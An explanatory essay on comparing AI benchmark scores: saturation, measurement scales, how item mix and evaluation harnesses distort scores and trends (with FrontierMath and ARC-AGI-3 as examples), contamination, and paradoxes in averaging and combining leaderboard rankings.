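# Can AI benchmarks be compared with one another, and can milestones replace them?

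## Benchmarks, milestones and what comparing them means

Companies that build AI models report most of their progress as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. There are benchmarks for mathematics, programming, science questions, computer use and much else, but each has its own tasks and scoring rule, and there is no agreed way to convert a score on one into a score on another. If a new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on both a mathematics test and a coding test, nobody can say which gain is larger.

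Published results raise the same difficulty. R&D World (2026) tabulated scores for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Mythos 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2. The scores were 59.0 and 49.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, taken without tools, and 95.5 and 88.6 on SWE-bench Verified, an easier software test. In points, the gain was largest on SWE-bench Pro (11.1) and smallest on SWE-bench Verified (6.9). But the failure rate fell by 61% on SWE-bench Verified, 36% on SWE-bench Pro and only 18% on Humanity's Last Exam. Both measures are reasonable, but they rank the gains differently, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer either.

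### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. The evaluator runs the model on every item, applies the scoring rule to each response and adds up the results. Some items allow only a pass or a fail, while others give partial credit. School tests work in much the same way. The most common total there, according to Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, is a weighted sum in which every weight is one:

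Y = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ, with every w = 1

Here V₁ is the score on the first item, w₁ is the weight of that item, and so on through all n items. Most AI benchmarks then divide by the number of items to get a percentage. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 300 problems in its three main tiers, so a score of 50% on those tiers means 150 solved problems. Two models that both score 50% may have solved quite different problems.

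The scoring rule can change the result considerably. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on interactive puzzles that they must solve by trial and error. Scores depend on both whether the model finishes and how few actions it needs because, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, completion alone would not show how efficiently the model had learned. Scores can also depend on how refusals are counted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines many questions on biology and cybersecurity, and an older model answers in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

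A model's score also depends on how the test is set up. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition, and varied how much text the model could write to itself before answering. It scored 22% with no such allowance, 47% with 16,000 tokens (fragments of words), 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. Evaluators do not yet agree on set-ups. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

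### Floor, ceiling and saturation

Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and a very bad model both score 0%, so their scores do not distinguish them. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, the score that guessing earns. At the ceiling, a good model and an extremely good one both score close to 100%.

Epoch AI's figures for three mathematics tests show both effects. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 looked equal on FrontierMath, where both scored 0% to the nearest whole point, but they scored 6% and 32% respectively on OTIS Mock AIME.

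The ceiling can also lie below 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or, on SWE-bench Verified, automatic checks that reject working code. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the ceiling as the highest score any model has reached. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to that ceiling. If the leading scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

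To measure the bunching they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a benchmark, and divide the gap by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone could easily produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the top five models are effectively tied. The standard error depends on the number of items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. On a 400-item test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, this raises the index from 0.24, which counts as low saturation, to 0.93, which counts as very high.

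Using the square root of n, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. That count depends heavily on the square root. When they used the full n instead, the benchmarks kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index also measures only how closely scores bunch together, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, which Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do with the available data. Age made less difference than might be expected. Of the benchmarks under two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If a test is sound, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task.

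According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Recently they have saturated faster. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 then reached 88% on a revised version of the set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench.

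Developers tend to stop reporting a test once it no longer separates their models, which leaves gaps in the record of scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) ran into this problem. The Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on either, so the models cannot be compared directly on those tests. A missing score does not prove that a test is saturated, since a developer may also leave it out because of cost or marketing.

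### Milestones

A milestone is a stated achievement that an AI system either has or has not reached. One example is beating the reigning world chess champion in a match, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Another is proving a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

*Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* describes milestones as specific capabilities on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. They are meant to give forecasters who disagree by decades something concrete to watch for. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking milestones directly and not combining them into one overall number.

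Benchmarks and milestones overlap, since "the first model to score 90% on this test" is itself a milestone. But a benchmark gives every model a score, including the weak ones, while a milestone shows only whether any model has reached it and, if so, when one first did.

### Four kinds of comparison

People who speak of comparing benchmarks may have any of four tasks in mind.

One is to rank models that took different tests, as in the Indian case. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is partly meant for this. That method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability that Epoch AI estimates from dozens of benchmarks.

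Comparing two benchmarks can also mean saying which is harder. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME is almost certainly the harder of the two. It is less clear whether a hard coding test is harder than a hard biology test.

People may also want to convert a score on one test into a score on another, as educational testing has long tried to do. In 1997 the US Congress asked the National Research Council whether one scale could link the many commercial and state school tests to each other and to the national assessment. The Council's committee started from the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A similar formula works for alternate forms of the SAT, the American college admissions test, because the forms are nearly identical. But the committee judged a single linking scale for the full range of school tests "not feasible", because the tests differed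 in content, format, margin of error and use, and each difference could make a converted score misleading. The committee added that one could even calculate a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test, but the resulting scores would be ambiguous because nobody can interpret performance in mathematics in terms of reading skills.

The last task is to compare the size or speed of gains. It includes the puzzle about the two 10-point gains and the question of whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up.

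### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How much a score can contribute to any of these depends on what kind of number it is. The standard classification, from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information. Three of its types matter here.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of things. His example is the scale of mineral hardness, on which diamond is 10 and corundum is 9. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so the one-point gap does not show how much harder diamond is.

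On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Celsius is such a scale. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But ratios depend on where the scale puts its zero, so 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C. The ratio between those two temperatures is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit.

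A ratio scale, such as those used for length and weight, has equal steps and a true zero. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale for temperature, and on it 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

| Comparison | Example | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models that took different tests | Is a model with only an MMLU score better than one with only a FrontierMath score? | Ordinal, with all the models on it |
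| Saying which test is harder | Is this coding test harder than that biology test? | Ordinal, with all the tests on it |
| Converting scores | What would 60% on one coding test be on another? | Ordinal for matching percentiles; interval for a straight-line formula |
| Comparing the size or speed of gains | Did the model improve more in mathematics or in coding? | Interval; ratio for "twice as capable" |

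Scores on one test can be converted to scores on another using only their order. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes a method for this called equipercentile equating, which treats two scores as equivalent if they fall at the same percentile on their respective tests. The method needs no units, but percentiles depend on a group of test-takers, and for AI that group is whichever models happen to have results.

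Comparing rates of progress requires only an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. "Progress was twice as fast this year as last" describes the ratio of two differences, and that ratio is the same on either scale. A true zero is needed for claims like "Capability doubles every year", which compare the levels themselves as a ratio.

A benchmark score appears to be a ratio scale, since a model that solves 40 items has solved twice as many as one that solves 20. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts this, but argues that people rarely care about the count itself, only about the ability behind it. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Real ability might rise with the square of the score, or with its logarithm. The models would rank in the same order either way, so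 the scores alone could not show which was true.

### Two forms of the claim

The claim that there is no good way to compare benchmarks can mean two quite different things.

The strong form of the objection is that no comparison between benchmarks means anything. Each test measures its own subject in its own unit, so a formula that connects two of them produces a meaningless number, as would a formula connecting reading scores to mathematics scores. If so, all four kinds of comparison fail, including rankings. Few critics go that far. The essay on the missing y-axis comes close and calls its own position "a counsel of despair", but it still allows that ordering "roughly works", meaning that a model with a higher score is probably the better one. It would be strong evidence against the objection if a ranking from one set of tests reliably predicted the order of models on quite different tests.

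The weak form holds that benchmarks can show the order of models but not the size of the differences between them. Lizka defends a view very close to this, arguing that benchmarks can rank models loosely and show whether a model can do a given thing yet, but do not support statements such as "progress is slowing" or "we are more than halfway to superhuman coding". Lizka makes an exception for measures with more natural units, including time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can usually complete, counted in human working time.

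Critics can argue that the weak form grants too much or too little. On the first side, Lizka mentions two Gemini 3 models. One solved about 60% of FrontierMath's main tiers and 5% of Tier 4, while the other solved about 40% and 20%, so it is unclear which is better at mathematics. If reversals like this are common, even the order of the models is in doubt.

It may instead grant too little, because its ban on comparing amounts rests on rules like those of Stevens, which test theorists have never fully accepted. Stevens himself allowed that psychologists often get useful results from averages that their ordinal scales do not strictly permit. Moses quotes the test theorists Lord and Novick, who in 1968 openly treated ordinal measurements as interval ones and argued that the only meaningful way to judge this procedure was by how useful the resulting scale was. On their view, someone can compare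 gains in AI capability without first proving that the steps on the scale are equal, provided that the scale predicts something worth knowing.

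## Why a point on one benchmark is not a point on another

Lizka bases the defence of the weak form on how benchmarks are built. Most benchmarks are assortments of tasks, and the score is the fraction that a model completes. When designers choose the tasks, they also determine how many fall within each range of ability. A small improvement in a model therefore earns many points in a range with many tasks, while a large improvement earns few in a range with few tasks. Lizka compares the result to a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others. Because the shape of a score curve depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the models, Lizka rejects claims about slowdowns and halfway points.

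The description of benchmarks is mostly accurate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published 40 rows of results, 37 of them percentages. FrontierMath fits the description exactly, since a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Some percentages are not simple fractions of tasks completed. OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, gives partial credit, and ARC-AGI-3 takes account of how many actions a model needs. The argument still applies to those tests, because someone has to decide how much each part of a task is worth.

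### The same three models on two tests

An invented example shows how much the choice of items can matter. Suppose every item has a difficulty from 1 to 10, and a model passes every item at or below its ability. Test P has items of difficulty 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Test Q has items of 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 9. A company releases three models, one a year, with abilities of 2, 4 and 6.

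| Ability | Newly passed on P | Score on P | Newly passed on Q | Score on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 40% | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 80% | 3 | 20% |
| 6 | 6 | 90% | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 80% |

Ability rose by 2 in both years, but the yearly gain fell from 40 points to 10 on P and rose from 10 points to 60 on Q. Progress therefore seems to slow sharply on P and speed up sharply on Q. The middle model also scores high on P but near the bottom on Q.

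In general, a model's score is the share of items at or below its ability, so the score rises at a speed that depends on two things:

speed of score = (share of items per unit of difficulty at the model's level) × (speed of ability)

A chart of scores over time shows only the product of how fast ability is improving and how densely the benchmark's items are packed at that level of difficulty. To work out how fast ability is improving, we need to know how densely the items are packed at each level, which requires a difficulty scale with equal steps.

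The example assumes such a scale, which the test results cannot supply. If someone relabels the three abilities as 4, 8 and 9 and renumbers the items to match, every model still passes the same items, but now P is the accurate test and progress has slowed. The scores therefore show that P and Q cannot both be right about speed, but not which one is wrong. Both tests still rank the models in the same order and show that each model improved on the last.

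If scores on tests of quite different subjects all started rising faster in the same month, faster progress would be a more likely explanation than clusters of items, as Lizka accepts. But designers want tests that separate current models, so many tests may have their items bunched around the same level of difficulty. One reader of Lizka's essay raised a different objection, that a trend that has been straight so far may well stay straight, whatever its units. That may be a good way to predict next year's score, but it doesn't show how much ability the score would represent.

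### FrontierMath

Lizka admits not knowing how distorted existing benchmarks are. FrontierMath, Lizka's main example, gives some idea because it is in effect two tests of the same subject. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 left 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Published scores normally exclude the 12 problems that are public, so one problem is worth about 0.35 percentage points on Tiers 1 to 3 and 2.4 on Tier 4.

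The results for three Anthropic models, all scored on the revised problems, nearly match the invented example. The figures for the two older models come from Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* and *Claude Opus 4.8*, pages that compare several models, and those for Fable 5 come from The Decoder.

| Anthropic model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 34% | 5% |
| Model released on April 16, 2026 | 70% | 32% |
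| Claude Fable 5, out by mid-June 2026 | 87% | 88% |

The gain from one model to the next fell from 36 points to 17 on Tiers 1 to 3 but rose from 27 to 56 on Tier 4. Because the second step took less than half as long as the first, monthly progress held roughly steady at about 8 points on Tiers 1 to 3 and became about five times as fast on Tier 4. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so chance may exaggerate the contrast. Even so, someone who followed only one set of tiers would have judged progress in the spring of 2026 quite differently from someone who followed only the other.

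Lizka also asks what it would mean for a model to score 50% on FrontierMath when an earlier one scored 30%. On the original 300 problems, the newer model would have solved 60 more. It would very likely be better at problems of this kind, and probably better at mathematics. But nobody could tell from the score whether training had improved its mathematics in general or had taught it one technique that 60 similar problems needed. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suspects that many FrontierMath problems can be solved by applying advanced techniques fairly directly, and look impossible mainly to people who do not know those techniques. This gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

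Settling the matter would require looking at which problems the newer model solved. Lizka argues that the benchmark then serves as a collection of useful test cases rather than a measuring instrument. Even the list of solved problems can differ between runs with the same score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website and one through Epoch AI's own testing software. Each run solved six problems, but they had only four in common.

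A score of 50% on Tier 4 does not mean that AI is halfway to mastering research mathematics, since models had almost finished the benchmark by late 2026 and plenty of research mathematics remained. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one problem out of 41, and by late November the best score that Epoch AI listed was 100%. In September Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems associated with Paul Erdős, all of them still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* explains that AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Astra solved 2 of the 68 in its official run, according to MindStudio, and 5 with repeated attempts that cost over $220,000. Meanwhile, the same model had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Neither Astra's 98% on Tier 4 nor its 3%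 on the Erdős problems is a sensible estimate of how much of mathematics AI can do.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both the easy and hard tiers, so the two models are not an example of a reversal, contrary to Lizka's claim. AIgazine reported that Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on Tier 4. Flash's score on Tiers 1 to 3 was only slightly lower, at 36%, but AIgazine reported that it fell well behind on Tier 4.

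The current scores contain one small reversal. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 88% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 78% on Tier 4, while Fable 5 scored 87% and 88%. The gap on Tier 4 comes to four problems, which chance could easily produce. Apart from that pair the order is remarkably consistent. The two Epoch AI pages give scores on both parts for seven models, not counting Fable 5:

| Part of FrontierMath | Scores of the seven models, in the same order |
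|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 34, 51, 60, 70, 74, 80, 88 |
| Tier 4 | 5, 17, 27, 32, 46, 56, 78 |

All seven models rank in the same order on both sets of mathematics problems. This is not much evidence, since it covers only seven models and both sets come from one organisation, and it doesn't show whether mathematics tests and coding tests would agree. But it supports the view that when a benchmark's questions change, the order of the models is preserved much better than the gaps between their scores.

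### Faulty and leaked questions

A model sometimes fails an item because the item itself contains an error. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and cautiously assumed that the true figure was 10%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the June revision, Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of all problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

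Errors on this scale change what every score means. If a third of the answer keys on a test are wrong, a model that answers every problem correctly scores only about 67%, and a model that scores 50% has solved three-quarters of the problems with correct keys. Digital Applied (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that scores rose across the board after the revision while the rankings stayed similar. Gemini 3 Flash scored 36% on the old Tiers 1 to 3 and 51% on the new ones. That 15-point gain is most of the rise from 30% to 50% in Lizka's example, and it came without a new model, although changes in Epoch AI's testing conditions may account for some of it.

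Leaked questions push scores the other way. If a model's training data included the questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, its score can rise without any rise in ability. FrontierMath is clearly vulnerable to this, because OpenAI funded it and has access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (January 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the 28 problems that OpenAI could see, along with their solutions, and the other 20 then in use, which Epoch AI had held back. The model solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. The held-back problems may have been easier, so the check is not conclusive, but it gives no sign that access inflated the score.

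ExploitBench, a computer security benchmark, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its older flaws may well appear in training data, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the recent version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so training on the older ones may not explain the whole drop. Astra's lead over Sol was 21.5 points on the original and 33.5 on the recent version. Its score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original and about 7 times Sol's on the recent version.

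Contamination can also occur when a model hasn't seen the exact questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an earlier stage of the ARC-AGI tests, found that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their knowledge covered a subject, and linked this to new forms of contamination.

### How far the set-up moves a score

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed how much a token allowance can matter. FrontierMath allows models a million tokens, and the software makes a model submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Models may also run Python code.

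OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measured the effect of two other settings. The researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. They traced much of the low score to the harness, the software that presents the test to the model and controls what it can remember. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters.

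OpenAI changed both settings, letting the model keep its reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off (a method called compaction). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the official score understates its model's ability, and the study covers only one model on one benchmark.

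But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect on games that it does not publish in full. It tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts), with both its standard harness and one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
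| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing only the harness moved the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. Effort strongly affected the score with one harness but barely affected it with the other. The standard harness scored lower and cost more, with the maximum-effort run costing about $26,000, compared with $17,000 for the other harness.

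ARC Prize now publishes and labels results from both harnesses, and treats neither as the correct one. The standard harness puts every company's models under the same conditions, which suits a comparison between companies. The other harness shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers use it. Mixing the two kinds of result in one table causes confusion. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists 99.9% for the new model with the favourable settings next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without them, and explains the difference in settings in a footnote. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so about 37 of the 92 points between the two models come from the set-up.

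Other rows of the table have similar footnotes. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Astra received an extra message about writing clean code, and on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the Claude scores come from a modified version. Few of these changes are likely to matter as much as the one on ARC-AGI-3. But without a controlled comparison, a reader can't tell how many points each change added or removed.

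### Scores with better units

Besides time horizons, Lizka exempts other measures that count something with a meaning outside the test, such as how much faster people work with AI help and how much profit an AI agent earns. Games also have their own units, such as Elo ratings in chess. Lizka is more cautious about broad collections of tasks, but makes some allowance for those whose designers sampled them carefully from a defined kind of work. Lizka's example is GDPval, which tries to use a representative sample of office and professional tasks and has judges compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which.

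ARC-AGI-3 shows both the appeal and the limits of a natural unit. It counts actions in a game, a unit that is the same for people and AIs. These counts form a ratio scale, so "half as many actions" has a clear meaning. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and on average 52% fewer per level. It is less clear how well this measures intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which ARC Prize notes is unlike most of the real world. Lizka accepts the same limitation for games in general, which give precise measurements but are further from the things people most want to know.

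One reader of the essay thought Lizka was asking too much. Schools and employers have long judged people by the percentage of questions they answer correctly, and this sorts people into jobs well enough to make them more productive. On this view, a statement like "this model does better than 80% of people on a task we care about" is as good a measurement as anyone needs.

The reply gives some reason to reject the idea that benchmark scores are worthless. But sorting people into jobs mostly requires ranking them, and Lizka already accepts that benchmarks can do that. Percentiles also show order but not the size of the differences. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile and moving from the 80th to the 90th both mean overtaking a tenth of the population, but the improvements in skill may not be equal. Once a model outperforms everyone, its percentile can't rise any further.

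Exams work for people partly because those who do well on them tend to do well at related practical work, and Burnham has argued that we can't count on the same correlations in AI systems. On an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham was fairly sure that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that many describe as PhD-level, can also answer other questions of the same kind. A high score might suggest that a human candidate can do the rest of a scientist's job, but it does not suggest that a model can.

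## Averaging scores and combining rankings

The easiest way to merge several benchmarks is to average the scores, but the choice of average can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, while model B scores 60% and 30%. The arithmetic mean, which adds the two scores and halves the total, is 50% for A and 45% for B. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the square root, is 30% for A and about 42% for B.

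The arithmetic and geometric means rank A and B differently because they weight gains differently. In an arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain counts the same on any benchmark. In a geometric mean, doubling a score counts the same, so a rise from 10% to 20% is worth as much as a rise from 45% to 90%. A has the higher arithmetic mean because it leads by 30 points on the first benchmark and trails by only 20 on the second. B has the higher geometric mean because its second score is three times A's, while A's first score is only 1.5 times B's. Choosing between the means requires deciding how much a gain on one benchmark is worth relative to a gain on the other, and the scores provide no basis for that decision.

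The ranking by geometric mean also depends on whether we count successes or failures. A fails 10% of the first benchmark and 90% of the second, and B fails 40% and 70%. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 30% for A and 53% for B, so now A looks better. The arithmetic mean puts A ahead either way.

### What computer engineers learned about averages

Engineers argued about how to average scores in the 1980s, when they wanted a single number for the speed of a computer. They often normalised their results by dividing each machine's running times by those of a reference machine. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of normalised results is misleading and that engineers should use the geometric mean.

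In an example from their paper, processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on two test programs, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. With X as the reference, Y's times become 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower than X. With Y as the reference, X's times become 2 and 0.5, and X looks 25% slower instead. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so by that measure the processors are equal.

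Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that this answer is consistent but "consistently wrong". For Smith, the faster computer is the one that finishes the same work in less time. If the first program makes up 60% of the work and the second 40%, Y needs 38 units of time on average and X needs 28. Y is also slower than the third processor, yet it has the best geometric mean of the three. Smith advised calculating the total time first and normalising afterwards. Averages of speeds can mislead even more than averages of normalised times. In another of Smith's examples, a computer that needed 1,001 seconds to run two programs had ten times the average speed of one that needed 40 seconds.

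Fleming and Wallace's argument applies to AI whenever someone divides scores by a reference, such as the human score on each benchmark. If people score 100% on the first benchmark and 40% on the second, A's results become 0.90 and 0.25 and B's become 0.60 and 0.75. B now has the higher arithmetic mean, although A had the higher mean on the raw scores. If people score 90% on both, A still has the higher arithmetic mean. B's geometric mean is higher than A's by the same ratio in both cases.

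But most AI scores are unnormalised percentages, and some are zero. A single zero, such as GPT-4o's on FrontierMath, makes a model's geometric mean zero, the same as if it had failed every test.

Smith's way of settling the dispute is also unavailable here, because correct answers on different benchmarks do not add up to anything like total time. A user who knows what work the model will do can still settle it. If the two benchmarks represent two kinds of task in a company's workload, the arithmetic mean, weighted by how common each kind is, gives the share of tasks that a model should complete. A is the better choice if the first kind makes up more than 40% of the work, and B if it makes up less. Two companies can reasonably choose different models, but a leaderboard for the general public has no workload from which to take its weights.

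### When majority comparison runs in a circle

Rankings seem to avoid the problem, since they need no exchange rate between points. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | A | B | C |
| Benchmark 2 | B | C | A |
| Benchmark 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on benchmarks 1 and 3, B beats model C on benchmarks 1 and 2, and C beats A on benchmarks 2 and 3. Each benchmark ranks the models in a clear order, but every model loses to another on two of the three benchmarks, so majority comparison gives no best model. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in 1785.

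Circles also occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines results from HELM, a test suite that records models' accuracy, speed and brevity. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The paper reports at least one such circle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

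The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem is about voters and candidates, but we can treat benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least two benchmarks and at least three models, no method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
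- **Social ordering:** it always produces a complete ranking with no circles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every benchmark puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, and not on where any other model comes.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single benchmark decides the overall order whatever the others show.

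Majority comparison fails the second condition because it can produce circles. Many AI leaderboards instead use the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. This always produces a ranking, but it fails the fourth condition.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tasks. From best to worst, four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3; three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1; and two tasks rank them 3, 1, 2. If a model gets a win each time it beats another model on a task, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, even though the order of the first three stays the same on every task. Model 2 beats the fourth model on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper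 prints 17 for model 1, but its rankings give 16.)

Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in HELM. They ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average position for accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

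Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, so, as Zhang and Hardt point out, it does not apply to averages of scores. A model's average stays the same whichever other models are on the leaderboard. But averaging avoids the theorem only by treating a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another, which is the assumption in dispute.

The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues tested 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, and majority comparison gave a ranking without circles in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. Circles never appeared when all three metrics measured accuracy, but they appeared in 19% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. The accuracy metrics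 were nearly identical, differing mainly in how strictly they matched the wording of an answer, so they could be expected to agree. Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and biology differ more than that, but they don't trade off against each other as accuracy and speed often do, so circles among them are probably uncommon.

A majority ranking is always consistent if the number of measures is odd and the measures are single-peaked. This means we can arrange the models in a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure rates one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Speed might be highest for the smallest model and accuracy for a large one. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern on all 57 subjects in 41% of their combinations of models and metrics. They recommend that benchmark designers check for it, or for circles directly, before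 publishing an overall ranking.

### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how fragile existing rankings are. They studied seven suites that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They calculated each suite's diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. They then searched for harmless-looking changes that would disturb the overall ranking as much as possible.

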